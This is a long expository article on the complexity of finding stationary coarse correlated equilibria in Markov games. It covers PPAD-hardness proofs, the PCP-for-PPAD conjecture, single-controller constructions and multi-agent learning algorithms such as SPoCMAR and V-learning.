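If the initial distribution is uniform, a non-perfect stationary Nash equilibrium with error $c/S$ is also a perfect one with error $c$. Since perfect equilibria are hard to find at constant error, non-perfect ones are hard to find at error $c/S$.

Requiring a constant average error over the states is much weaker than requiring a constant error at every state. A circuit with 1,000 gates gives a game with about 2,000 states, so a gain of 0.005 from deviating in one state adds only 0.0000025 to the average. The players can therefore behave arbitrarily in a small fraction of the states without violating the equilibrium condition. But if the average gain is at most ε, then at most a fraction √ε of the states can have a gain above √ε.

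A badly played state can break only one gate. The argument for the sum gate used only the players' incentives at $w$ and $v_3$, and it worked for any input values, even wrong ones. Each of these states is the helper or output of just one gate. An equilibrium with a small constant average error therefore gives values that satisfy all but a small fraction of the gates. This is useful only if such partial solutions are hard to find.

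For constants ε and δ, let (ε, δ)-GCircuit be the problem of finding values that satisfy all but a δ fraction of the gates to within an error of ε. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is that End-of-the-Line reduces to this problem in polynomial time for some constants ε, δ > 0. The name refers to the PCP theorem for NP, which implies that even if a formula is satisfiable, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies more than a certain constant fraction of its clauses.

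The fixed-point circuits in the earlier hardness proof become easy to solve if the three gates that feed the new coordinates back may fail, because we can then pick any point and evaluate the remaining gates in order. These three gates are a vanishing fraction of a large circuit. A proof of the conjecture therefore has to spread the difficulty over the whole circuit, so that the circuit stays hard when any small fraction of its gates fail.

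### The status of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed the conjecture in a stronger form, in which the circuit is at most a polylogarithmic factor larger than the End-of-the-Line instance. They hoped to use it to prove that finding approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games takes quasi-polynomial time. Rubinstein later proved this without the conjecture, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

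That history suggested an objection to every result that relies on the conjecture, since the conjecture may be false or the result may have a direct proof that doesn't need it. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets purchase divisible goods, and the problem is to find prices at which supply meets demand while each buyer gets a nearly optimal bundle. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, April 2026) proved that for a broad class of these markets, the problem is PPAD-hard at some constant accuracy if and only if the conjecture holds, so a direct proof of that hardness would also prove the conjecture.

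Deligkas and colleagues also proved that two other statements are equivalent to the conjecture. The first replaces generalized circuits with Pure-Circuit, whose nodes take the values 0, 1 or ⊥ (undetermined) and whose gates are logical gates and a PURIFY gate with one input and two outputs. Both outputs of PURIFY must copy the input if it is 0 or 1, and at least one output must be 0 or 1 if the input is ⊥. The statement is that, for some constant δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates of a Pure-Circuit instance. It is a better starting point for hardness proofs, because a reduction only has to simulate logical gates and PURIFY. The equivalence holds even if every node is an input to exactly one gate. The second statement makes it easier to prove that a given hardness result needs the conjecture.

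Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found limits on how many gates may fail. For every constant ε > 0, they solve (ε, δ)-GCircuit in polynomial time if δ is above 1/5. Leave out the constant gates, and let $N_1$ be the number of gates with one input and $N_2$ the number with two. The algorithm constructs two assignments and keeps the better one. The first sets every non-constant node to 0. This satisfies every gate with two non-constant inputs, since, for example, 0 + 0 = 0, so at most $N_1$ gates fail. For the second, it gives up on about $N_2/4$ gates, chosen so that the remaining loops have bounded size, and solves those loops by exhaustive search. Five times the smaller number of failures is at most about

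$$N_1 + 4 \cdot \frac{N_2}{4} = N_1 + N_2,$$

so at most about a fifth of the gates fail. For Pure-Circuit with one use per node, the corresponding limit is 1/8. The conjecture can therefore hold only for smaller values of δ, unless every problem in PPAD is easy.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in its original, stronger form. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the manuscript, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". If the proof is correct, non-perfect stationary CCE are PPAD-hard at constant error without any further assumption. Some papers from the same month still treat the conjecture as an assumption, including *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) and a paper by Anagnostides and colleagues, who want human experts to verify the proof first.

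The stronger form would also imply a lower bound on running time. Each gate adds only a constant number of states, so an End-of-the-Line instance of size $s$ would become a game whose number of states $S$ is $s$ times a polylogarithmic factor. Under the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, for any fixed $c < 1$, no algorithm could then find a stationary CCE with small constant error in time $2^{S^c}$.

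Exhaustive search comes close to matching this bound. In a turn-based game with two actions per state, a policy is a list of $S$ probabilities. If we round each probability of an equilibrium to the nearest multiple of 1/40, then at γ = 1/2 each value changes by at most 0.05, and so does the value of the best deviation. The rounded policy is therefore a 0.1-perfect equilibrium, so we only need to check $41^S$ candidates. With ten states this is about $10^{16}$, so the search quickly becomes impractical as states are added, even for such a large error.

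### Membership in PPAD and other proofs

Deng, Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD. Farina and colleagues observe that this covers CCE as well, since every perfect Nash equilibrium is also a perfect CCE. Together with the hardness result, this makes finding a stationary approximate CCE PPAD-complete, so it is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game.

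Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford reached a similar result at the same time. Their 2022 paper on infinite-horizon stochastic games proves that finding stationary Nash equilibria of discounted games is in PPAD, and is PPAD-hard even when the games are turn-based. Although the paper is about Nash equilibria, the hardness extends to CCE because the two coincide in turn-based games. They also identify conditions on the rewards that make turn-based games easy.

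In 2025 Hansen and Nie gave another reduction, from Pure-Circuit, and proved hardness for larger errors. Logical gates help because a gadget only needs to distinguish 0 from 1. A PURIFY gate, for example, needs no helper state. Player 1 controls the input state $u$ and takes action 1 there with probability $x$. Player 2 earns 1 whenever player 1 takes action 1. Player 2 controls both output states. At each, action 1 leads to $u$ and action 0 leads to an exit, which is worth 1/3 to player 2 at the first output and 2/3 at the second.

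With γ = 0.01, reaching $u$ is worth $x$ to player 2, up to an error of 0.01. If $x$ is 0 or 1, player 2 makes the same choice at both outputs, and both outputs copy the input. If $x$ is 0.5, going to $u$ is better than the first exit and worse than the second, so the outputs are 1 and 0. Player 2 can be undecided at one output if $x$ is very close to 1/3 or 2/3, but never at both, because one of these thresholds is always at least 1/6 away from $x$. At the output with that threshold, player 2 prefers one choice by at least 0.0015, which is five times the margin that the sum gadget had for an output error of 0.1.

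Different players control the input and the outputs here, so the circuit has to alternate between the players. Copying the nodes solves this too, because if player 2 controls the originals and player 1 controls a copy of each, every gate can read the copies and write to the originals.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not cover time-dependent policies, which are easy to find even in the hard games. At γ = 1/2, the steps after the 31st are discounted so heavily that a deviation there gains less than $10^{-9}$. Backward induction over 31 steps therefore gives an equilibrium within the tolerable error of the example above, which was about $1.25 \times 10^{-9}$.

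This policy doesn't solve the circuit because its values at one step only have to be consistent with its values at the next. For example, three NOT gates can form a ring, built from states where action 0 leads to the previous node and action 1 leads to an exit worth 1/2. If all three nodes have value 0 at one step, they all have value 1 at the step before and 0 at the step before that. This alternation is consistent with backward induction, but a stationary policy has the same values at every step, and here they are near 1/2.

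The theorems are also worst-case results. No polynomial-time algorithm handles every game unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the games in the proof encode circuits and may not resemble models of firms or drivers. In experiments by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, value iteration often found a stationary equilibrium of small random games. The hardness results also require the number of states to grow. With two players and a fixed number of states and actions, the grid search above runs in polynomial time.

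The error constant in the original theorems is unspecified and probably tiny, because it comes from the constant in the circuit problem and shrinks further because of the square root. The theorems therefore don't rule out a fast algorithm for finding a stationary CCE with an error of, say, 0.1. The proofs also use turn-based games, where a mediator has nothing to coordinate, so they don't show whether correlation would make the problem easier in games where both players matter in the same state.

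## Whether the hardness is only Nash hardness in disguise

The 2022 hardness proof relies on equilibrium collapse, the property of turn-based games that the players' marginal strategies from a CCE, played independently, form a Nash equilibrium. The CCE theorem therefore restates a theorem about stationary Nash equilibria, and it leaves open whether correlation makes equilibria easier to compute in games without this property.

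Hard games whose CCE do not collapse to Nash equilibria would not by themselves show that the hardness is more than Nash hardness. One could take any hard turn-based game and add a separate state in which the two players play Chicken. The CCE of the larger game do not collapse, but all of its hardness comes from the turn-based part.

Single-controller games are a better test. In these games, one player decides all transitions, while every player may affect the rewards. For example, a defender may choose how to reconfigure a computer network while an attacker affects only the damage done. The 2022 gadgets don't work here because they require one player to choose where play goes from the helper state and the other to choose where it goes from the output.

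In July 2026, Farina and colleagues proved that finding a stationary CCE of a single-controller game is PPAD-complete, even with two players and two actions each.

### Pure-Circuit

The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a circuit problem with node values 0, 1 and ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues designed it to make the constraints on each gate as weak as possible. Each node is the output of at most one gate, and there are three types of gate.

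| Gate | Condition |
|---|---|
| NOT | An input of 0 gives 1, and an input of 1 gives 0 |
| OR | Two inputs of 0 give 0, and an input of 1 gives 1 whatever the other input is |
| PURIFY (one input, two outputs) | Both outputs copy an input of 0 or 1; if the input is ⊥, at least one output is 0 or 1 |

In all other cases the output can take any value. Without PURIFY, assigning ⊥ everywhere would solve every circuit. The OR gate must also output 1 when one input is 1 and the other is ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues show that the problem is PPAD-complete, but has a polynomial-time algorithm if either PURIFY or this condition on OR is dropped. The problem has no error parameter, so a reduction from it loses accuracy only in the game that simulates the gates.

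### A circuit inside a game with one controller

In the game of Farina and colleagues, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 1/16. The two players are a controller and a matcher. Each node becomes a state in which both choose 0 or 1. The matcher earns 1 if the two actions agree, and the controller earns 1 if the matcher plays 1. The actions and rewards are the same at every node, so the transitions have to encode the gates. The game also has exit states, where play stays forever and the controller earns a fixed reward at every step.

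A node has value 0 if the matcher plays 1 there with probability $p \le 1/4$, value 1 if $p \ge 3/4$, and value ⊥ otherwise. The controller earns 1 whenever the matcher plays 1, so going to that node is worth to the controller between $\tfrac{15}{16}p$ and $\tfrac{15}{16}p + \tfrac{1}{16}$. The controller can therefore compare a node with an exit, and each gate sets up such a comparison at its output.

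| Output of | Controller's action 0 leads to | Controller's action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input | an exit worth 1/2 |
| OR | an exit worth 21/64 | either input, with probability 1/2 each |
| PURIFY, first output | an exit worth 89/128 | the input |
| PURIFY, second output | an exit worth 39/128 | the input |

In the NOT gate, going to the input is worth at most 19/64 if the input is 0, so the controller prefers action 1, and at least 45/64 if the input is 1, so the controller prefers action 0. The PURIFY gate uses two exits with different values, as Hansen and Nie's does. The input is worth at most 88/128 when $p \le 2/3$, which makes the first output 0, and at least 40/128 when $p \ge 1/3$, which makes the second output 1, so at least one output is always 0 or 1.

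The controller's preferences must still affect the matcher's actions, because those actions define the values. Two conditions ensure this in every perfect ε-CCE with ε below 1/65,536.

*Controller-forcing.* If one action leads to a next state worth at least 1/256 more than the other, the controller plays the better action with probability at least 15/16. The controller's immediate reward depends only on the matcher's action, and the next state depends only on the controller's. Correlation between the two actions therefore makes no difference to the controller, who loses nothing by ignoring the mediator. If the controller played the worse action with probability above 1/16, switching would gain more than

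$$\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{256} = \tfrac{1}{65{,}536}.$$

*Copying.* If the controller plays an action with probability at least 15/16, the matcher plays the same action with probability above 3/4. Suppose the controller plays 1 with probability 15/16 and the matcher plays 1 with probability only 3/4. However cleverly the mediator correlates them, they disagree at least 3/16 of the time, so the matcher earns at most 13/16 by obeying and 15/16 by committing to 1. The matcher pays for this by losing the mediator's help in all later states, but at this discount factor everything after the current step has a weight of only 1/16. The net gain is at least

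$$\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac18 - \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{7}{128},$$

far more than ε.

Neither argument assumes that the players act independently. When the controller has no clear preference, the mediator may correlate the two players in any way, but the gate then allows any output. The matcher's probabilities therefore always give a solution of the circuit.

The bound of 1/65,536 is explicit, unlike the constant in the 2022 theorem. Slowing the game down extends the result to every fixed discount factor from 1/16 up to 1. At γ = 1/2, for instance, play moves on with probability 1/15 at each step and otherwise stays in the same state, which leaves the value of every stationary policy unchanged.

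### When only the average gain counts

In a non-perfect CCE, a player's loss from deviating in one state can offset the gain from deviating in another, so a correlated policy can be an equilibrium even when copying fails. If the mediator has both players follow the same fair coin in some state, the matcher always earns 1 there but would earn only 1/2 after deviating. That loss could cancel what the matcher would gain by deviating in states where copying fails.

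Farina and colleagues prevent this by paying the controller a small bonus λ, below 1/180, whenever the two actions differ. In the state with the shared coin, a controller who tosses a separate coin instead collects the bonus half the time. In general, let $M$ be the probability that the actions agree, let $M'$ be what it would be if both players kept their own probabilities but drew independently, and let $B$ be the best probability of agreement that the matcher can get by committing to one action. Per visit, the matcher gains $B - M$ by committing, and the controller gains $\lambda(M - M')$ by drawing independently. Neither deviation changes which states play visits, so we can add the matcher's gain to $1/\lambda$ times the controller's:

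$$(B - M) + (M - M') = B - M'.$$

The difference $B - M'$ no longer depends on the correlation. It is never negative, and it is at least 7/32 wherever copying fails. Since neither player can gain more than ε on average by deviating, copying can fail in only a small share of states.

This proves hardness at constant error if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. Without the conjecture, it proves hardness only when the error is below a constant divided by $S^2$, where $S$ is the number of states. This is weaker than the 2022 result, which proves hardness at error $c/S$ for a constant $c$.

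### A CCE that solves its circuit and does not collapse

Farina and colleagues work through a circuit with three gates: $d$ is NOT $a$, $e$ is $d$ OR $b$, and a PURIFY gate takes $e$ as input and outputs $h_0$ and $h_1$. In state $a$, the mediator tells both players to play 0 with probability 4/5 and both to play 1 with probability 1/5. In state $b$, the players toss separate fair coins, and in the other four states both always play 1. The matcher's probabilities give $a = 0$, $b = ⊥$ and 1 everywhere else, which satisfies all three gates. Without the bonus, no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state, so the policy is an exact perfect CCE.

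If the players drew their actions independently in state $a$ with the same probabilities, the actions would agree with probability 0.68. The matcher could raise this to 0.8 by always playing 0, so the independent version is not a Nash equilibrium.

On its own, the example is not very strong evidence. The circuit has no cycle, so anyone can solve it gate by gate, and the correlation occurs in a state where the controller's action has no effect on what happens next. It looks much like the Chicken state attached to a turn-based game. A positive result gives better evidence. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds a stationary approximate Nash equilibrium of any single-controller game whose CCE collapse, in a number of steps polynomial in the natural parameters of the game. So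 if a family of single-controller games is hard, its CCE cannot all collapse, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. In the Chicken construction, by contrast, the hardness does not depend on the failure to collapse.

In a loose sense, the hardness of every PPAD-complete problem is Nash hardness, because it and the problem of computing a two-player Nash equilibrium reduce to each other. But removing the correlation from a stationary CCE no longer gives a Nash equilibrium of the same game.

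### Why the minimax proof does not carry over

Hart and Schmeidler proved that correlated equilibria exist in one-shot games by having a mediator play a zero-sum game against a deviator. A similar argument looked possible for Markov games with a single controller. The mediator and the deviator would play a two-player zero-sum Markov game, which Shapley's method solves using a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer together.

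Farina and colleagues trace the failure to constraints that link different states. To check whether the controller gains by deviating, one must compare a run of the game in which it obeys with one in which it deviates. The same state may come up at step 3 in one run and at step 8 in the other, and a stationary mediator must use the same distribution there both times. Relaxing these constraints lets in solutions that are not stationary CCE. In Shapley's games, a player's choice in one state never restricts the choice in another, so his method can treat the states one by one.

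The hardness theorem suggests that no cleverer contraction will work. Each application of a contraction moves the current point less than the one before, which gives a measure of progress. This would place the problem in PLS, the class of search problems whose solutions are local optima and where it is easy to find a better neighbour of any candidate that is not a solution. Because finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, all of PPAD would then lie inside PLS, which Farina and colleagues call unexpected. With a contraction as strong as Shapley's and a discount factor of 1/16, a few repetitions would come close to the fixed point. If such a point gave an approximate CCE, every problem in PPAD would be efficiently solvable. The argument applies only to contractions that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

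### Where the boundary runs

Stationary CCE remain easy to find in several classes of game, and collapse alone does not decide which.

| Who controls the transitions | Rewards | Do CCE always collapse? | Finding a stationary CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two players | Zero-sum | Yes | Easy |
| One player throughout | Zero-sum polymatrix | Yes | Easy |
| A player who depends on the state | Zero-sum polymatrix | Yes | PPAD-hard |
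| One player throughout | Any | No | PPAD-hard |
| One player throughout | Set by the other players only | No | Easy |

The last row has a short proof. If the controller has no influence on rewards, the other players can play a CCE of the current one-shot game in every state, because their actions don't affect which state comes next. The controller then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The hard games of Farina and colleagues are only slightly outside this class. In the perfect version, the controller's action affects the rewards in only one place, where the matcher earns 1 for agreeing with it.

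For two-player zero-sum games, *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* proves in a few lines that CCEs collapse to Nash equilibria. Let $v$ be player 1's expected payoff under an ε-CCE. A player who deviates faces only the other player's marginal strategy, so player 1 can get at most $v + ε$ against player 2's marginal, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below $v - ε$ against player 1's marginal. If both play their marginals independently, player 1 therefore gets between $v - ε$ and $v + ε$, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

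With more players, the same paper assumes that the rewards in each state form a zero-sum polymatrix game and that one player, who may differ from state to state, controls the transition. Correlation among a deviator's opponents then doesn't matter, since the deviator's reward is a sum of separate contributions from each of them and the next state depends on one player's action. Each of the $n$ players can thus expect at most ε more from deviating against the independent version than from obeying the original CCE. The players' values sum to zero under both policies, so their largest gains from deviating against the independent version sum to at most $nε$. Since no player's largest gain is negative, each is at most $nε$.

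Collapse can fail if two players control a transition together. In what amounts to the paper's example, two players each choose twice whether to harvest a field, for a reward of 1/20, or hold back. If both harvest the first time, the field is ruined and each loses 1/2 at the second step. A third player, who has no choices, receives the negative of their combined reward, which makes the game zero-sum. If a mediator picks one player at random each time to harvest alone, each expects a total of 1/20 and neither can gain by deviating. If the players instead harvest independently, each half the time, they ruin the field one time in four and each expects to lose 13/160. A player who held back first and harvested second would earn 1/20, so independent play at these rates is not a Nash equilibrium. The example does not show that such games are hard, and the paper leaves open whether a fast algorithm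 exists for finding their Nash equilibria.

Whenever collapse holds, one can compute a time-dependent CCE by backward induction and get a time-dependent Nash equilibrium by having each player follow their own marginal policy. For stationary policies, this helps only if a stationary CCE is easy to find. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* shows that it may not be, by turning a hard two-player turn-based game into a zero-sum game with a third player who never acts. In a state where player 1 moves and the original rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$, player 1 pays $r_2$ to player 2 and receives $r_1 + r_2$ from the third player. States where player 2 moves work the same way, with the roles swapped. All payments are now pairwise and sum to zero, and the two original players have the same incentives as before.

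The three players in this construction interact in a triangle. The paper proves hardness for networks that contain a triangle or a path of three links. Every connected network contains at least one of these unless it is a star, in which one central player interacts with each of the others. In the paper's model, only the centre of a star with three or more players can influence transitions, so these are single-controller games and the algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues applies.

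In that algorithm, each player repeatedly adjusts their own policy in the direction that raises their own value, and uses the latest adjustment to predict the next, as in Optimistic Hedge. The usual convergence proof needs these adjustments to point, on balance, towards an equilibrium. That condition fails even in some two-player zero-sum games with one controller, because the adjustment weights a state by how often play visits it now, while the benefit of moving to the equilibrium depends on how often play would visit it after the move. For players without control, the two frequencies are equal. For the controller, their ratio is the product of one factor that depends on the current policy and another that depends on the equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues build the first factor into the update by dividing the controller's adjustment in each state by the expected number of visits, and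 the second never changes. The number of steps grows like $1/ε^2$. With several controllers, the ratio does not split this way.

Farina and colleagues describe the collapse of CCE to Nash equilibria as a tight barrier for single-controller games. This holds for classes of games but not for every individual game. For example, Chicken repeated forever in one state is a single-controller game whose CCE do not collapse, yet a linear program finds a stationary CCE.

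### Letting the players share a seed

The hardness also depends on the mediator making a new random draw at every visit. Farina and colleagues show that simple learning finds a CCE of any single-controller game if the mediator can instead draw one random seed at the start and use it throughout.

Values are not linear in a stationary policy, which normally gets in the way of learning. With one controller there is a way around this. Let $d(s,b)$ be the discounted share of time that the controller spends in state $s$ playing $b$. These numbers, called an occupancy measure, depend on nobody else's behaviour. They are the non-negative solutions of the linear equations

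$$\sum_b d(s,b) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',b'} P(s \mid s',b')\, d(s',b') \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

and the controller's policy follows from them by rescaling within each state. If the others play $\pi_{-C}$, player $i$'s value is

$$\sum_{s,b} d(s,b)\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{-C}(s)}\, r_i(s,b,a),$$

which is linear in $d$ when the other policies are fixed, and linear in each other player's policy when everything else is fixed. The controller can therefore run a low-regret algorithm over occupancy measures while the others run one over their own policies. If the mediator picks one of the rounds at random and has everyone follow that round's policies for the whole game, the result is an approximate CCE.

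Averaging the rounds into a stationary Markov policy, with each round weighted in each state by how often it visits that state, can break the equilibrium condition for the controller. The average preserves the value for every player who obeys, and the players without control still cannot gain by deviating. For example, suppose the controller first chooses between visiting the matcher and staying out, which gives the controller a reward of 0.6. Visiting gives a reward of 1 if the matcher is welcoming and 0 if not, and the matcher's own rewards never vary. The mediator flips a fair coin. On heads, the controller visits and the matcher is welcoming. On tails, the controller stays out and the matcher would have been unwelcoming. Leaving discounting aside, obeying is worth 0.8 to the controller, always visiting is worth 0.5 and always staying out is worth 0.6. In the averaged policy, the matcher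 is always welcoming, because only rounds with visits count toward the average in the matcher's state. Obeying is still worth 0.8, but always visiting is now worth 1.

The seeded guarantee covers only deviations to stationary policies, not deviations by a player who remembers earlier actions and uses them to guess the seed. Farina and colleagues leave open whether such learning is possible without a single controller. Foster and colleagues proved that if deviating players can remember earlier actions, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sequence of independent Markov policies that gives both players low regret in general two-player Markov games, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

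## Learning an equilibrium of an unknown game

Backward induction requires knowing the game's rewards and transition probabilities. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment without knowing these numbers in advance, and they learn what an action does only by trying it.

In the model of Daskalakis and colleagues, the players know the states, the number of steps $H$ and their own actions. They can choose a joint policy, play one episode with it, and observe the trajectory, which consists of the states they visited, the actions they took and the rewards they received. Each episode starts from a state drawn from the initial distribution μ. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of trajectories it needs. Because the sampled trajectories may be unrepresentative, the algorithm only has to output an ε-CCE with probability at least 1 − δ. A discounted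 game can be cut off after enough steps, so it is enough to study games with $H$ steps and undiscounted rewards between −1 and 1.

### States that play hardly ever reaches

Suppose some state comes up once in a million episodes, whatever the players do. After 100,000 episodes the players have probably never seen it, so they cannot know how to play there. A perfect equilibrium requires good play in every state, so no algorithm can learn one in this model without an enormous number of episodes. If no policy reaches the state, no number of episodes is enough. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore aim for a non-perfect CCE, which limits the gain from deviating only on average over the first state. A mistake in the rare state lowers a player's payoff by at most $2H$, and so changes this average gain by at most $2H$ millionths.

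Other states are rare only because no player has learned how to reach them. An example is a lock with ten steps, at each of which one player has five actions. One action keeps play on track, and the other four send it off track for good. The only reward is 1 for still being on track after the tenth step. A player who acts at random succeeds on average once in $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ episodes, but a player who knows the right actions succeeds every time. A policy under which the player misses this reward is therefore not an equilibrium, so a learning algorithm has to search for states of this kind.

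The search is unnecessary if the players have a simulator that they can start in any state. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) gives an algorithm for learning CCE in that easier setting.

### The curse of multi-agents

Ten players with five actions each also have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, and that is in a single state. An algorithm that estimates the reward and the next state for every joint action has to try all of them, many times over. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the bound for such an algorithm, which Qinghua Liu and co-authors designed in 2021:

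$$\frac{H^5 S^2 \prod_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|A_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s actions. The product grows exponentially with the number of players, which researchers call the curse of multi-agents. The largest single action set, by contrast, still has only five actions.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) notes that the curse is unavoidable for Nash equilibria, even in one-shot games. Some games with special structure are exceptions, such as Markov potential games, in which a single function gives what each player gains by changing policy.

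A CCE is easier to learn because a player doesn't need to know the whole table. Each player only needs to know how well their own actions do against the others' current behaviour, and if all players minimise regret, their average play approaches a CCE. Hedge requires the loss of every action in each round, while a bandit algorithm uses only the loss of the action played. It estimates that action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of playing the action, and it sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. If an action has probability 1/5 and a loss of 0.6, the estimate is 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. With $B$ actions, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most about $\sqrt{TB}$, up to logarithms, so an average regret of $\varepsilon$ takes about $B/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 500 rounds times logarithmic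 factors, regardless of the number of other players.

### The SPoCMAR algorithm

SPoCMAR, short for "Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax", runs bandit algorithms inside backward induction. It keeps a list, initially empty, of pairs of a step $h$ and a state $s$ that the players know how to reach, and stores a policy for reaching each pair. Each stage goes as follows.

1. The players work backwards from step $H$ to step 1. When they come to step $h$, each player starts a fresh bandit learner in every state.
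2. They replay each stored policy that leads to a listed state at step $h$, and also a policy under which everyone acts uniformly at random, for $K$ episodes each. They follow the policy for the first $h-1$ steps, and at step $h$ the bandit learners choose the actions. Later steps of the episode don't matter.
3. In a listed pair, each learner's payoff is the player's reward plus the player's estimated value of the next state, which the backward loop has already calculated. In an unlisted pair, the payoff is $H+1-h$, the most that anyone could earn from there, whatever the action.
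4. The new policy for step $h$ in state $s$ is to pick one of this stage's visits to that pair at random and repeat the joint action that the players took then. Its estimated value is the average payoff over these visits, or $H+1-h$ if the pair is unlisted.
5. After step 1, the players join the one-step policies into a policy for the whole game. They play it for a number of episodes and count how often each pair comes up.
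6. If an unlisted pair comes up in at least a fraction $p$ of these episodes, they list it, store the new policy as the way to reach it, and begin another stage. If there is no such pair, they stop and output the policy.

Every stage except the last lists at least one new pair, and there are only $HS$ pairs, so the algorithm always stops.

The high payoffs for unlisted pairs come from Rmax, an older single-agent method, and they make the players explore. The lock has two states, on track and off track, and $H = 11$. Daskalakis and colleagues set $p = \varepsilon/(16SH^2)$, which is about 0.000026 for ε = 0.1. In the first stage every action looks equally good, so the player acts more or less at random. Play is still on track at step 7 in one episode out of 15,625, which is often enough to list the pair, but at step 8 in only one out of 78,125, which is too rare. In the second stage, being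 on track at step 8 therefore has the highest possible value, 4, while being off track has value 0. The learners at steps 1 to 7 find the right actions, and the new policy usually gets to step 8. From there, three random guesses reach the prize with probability 1/125, so the players can list every remaining pair. In the third stage all values are real estimates, and the player learns the whole code. Random search would have needed millions of episodes to see the prize once, and that number would grow fivefold with each extra step.

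### The number of trajectories

Theorem 4.2 of Daskalakis and colleagues states that SPoCMAR finds a time-dependent Markov ε-CCE, with high probability, after at most about

$$\frac{H^{10} S^3 \max_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^3}$$

trajectories, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The number of players enters only through a logarithm, because the estimates have to be right for all players at once. The running time is also polynomial.

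Each factor can be traced through the algorithm. The players need good estimates in every listed pair. Payoffs can be as large as $H$, the errors of up to $H$ steps add up, and the resulting value has to be accurate to about ε/H, so about $H^6 \max_i |A_i|/\varepsilon^2$ visits per pair are enough. A stored policy may reach its target in only a fraction $p/2$ of episodes, so the number of episodes per stored policy is larger by a factor of about $1/p$, or $SH^2/\varepsilon$. There are up to $S$ stored policies per step, $H$ steps per stage and $SH$ stages. Altogether,

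$$SH \cdot H \cdot S \cdot \frac{H^6 \max_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^2} \cdot \frac{SH^2}{\varepsilon} = \frac{H^{10} S^3 \max_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

The third power of ε is thus the price of rare states.

### Why it is safe to stop

When SPoCMAR stops, some pairs may still be unlisted, and the players don't know what happens there. The proof has to show that no player could gain by deviating towards one of them. Daskalakis and colleagues compare the true game with an optimistic one, in which a player who reaches an unlisted pair earns 1 at that step and every later step. The two games are the same in listed pairs.

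The output policy is nearly a CCE of the optimistic game. The bandit learners have low regret, so a player gains at most $\varepsilon/(8H)$ by switching action at one step, measured with the estimated values. Each estimate is within $\varepsilon/(4H)$ of the true value in the optimistic game, and the comparison uses two of them, so the real gain per step is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{8H} + 2\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{4H} = \frac{5\varepsilon}{8H}.$$

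Over $H$ steps this makes at most 5ε/8.

A deviation earns at least as much in the optimistic game as in the true one, because the optimistic game only raises rewards. Obeying earns nearly the same in both, because the stopping rule guarantees that the output policy rarely reaches an unlisted pair. The two values differ by at most $2H^2(pS + p/2) \le 3ε/16$. A deviating player therefore gains at most $5ε/8 + 3ε/16 = 13ε/16 < ε$ in the true game.

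In the lock, a policy that never tries the code fails this test. A player could deviate to reach an unlisted pair and collect its large imaginary reward, so the policy is not a CCE of the optimistic game.

### What the shared randomness is for

In SPoCMAR, players don't need to see each other's actions or rewards. Each remembers only their own action at each visit to a state. To play the learned policy in a state with, say, 1,000 recorded visits, the players use a shared random number between 1 and 1,000. If it is 417, each repeats their own action from the 417th visit, so together they reproduce a joint action that was actually played. If each player drew a number separately, their actions would be independent and, as in Chicken, the result might not be an equilibrium.

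The players draw a new public random number at every step. Given the current state, past actions therefore provide no information about the next ones, which makes the policy Markov. The players also need these numbers during learning, because the stored policies they have to replay are correlated too.

### V-learning and the bounds that followed

Several papers from October 2021, including work by Jin and colleagues and *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021), had already avoided the curse of multi-agents with an algorithm called V-learning. Each player keeps one value estimate and one bandit learner for every state and step, and the learners for all steps train during the same episodes. The players train fully independently, without public random numbers. The algorithm needs at most about $H^5 S \max_i |A_i|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

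The difficulty comes in extracting a policy. While the learner at step 1 is adapting, the behaviour at step 2 keeps changing, so the value estimate at step 1 mixes many past versions of step 2. The output policy has to recreate this mixture. To do so, the players use a shared seed to draw a random past episode. At each step they pick a random earlier visit to the current state, play as they did then, and continue from that visit's episode. What they play at step 2 thus depends on the draw at step 1, so the policy is not Markov, and the players have to keep the record of their training. Foster and colleagues note that the equilibrium still holds against deviating players who remember the history, as SPoCMAR's does.

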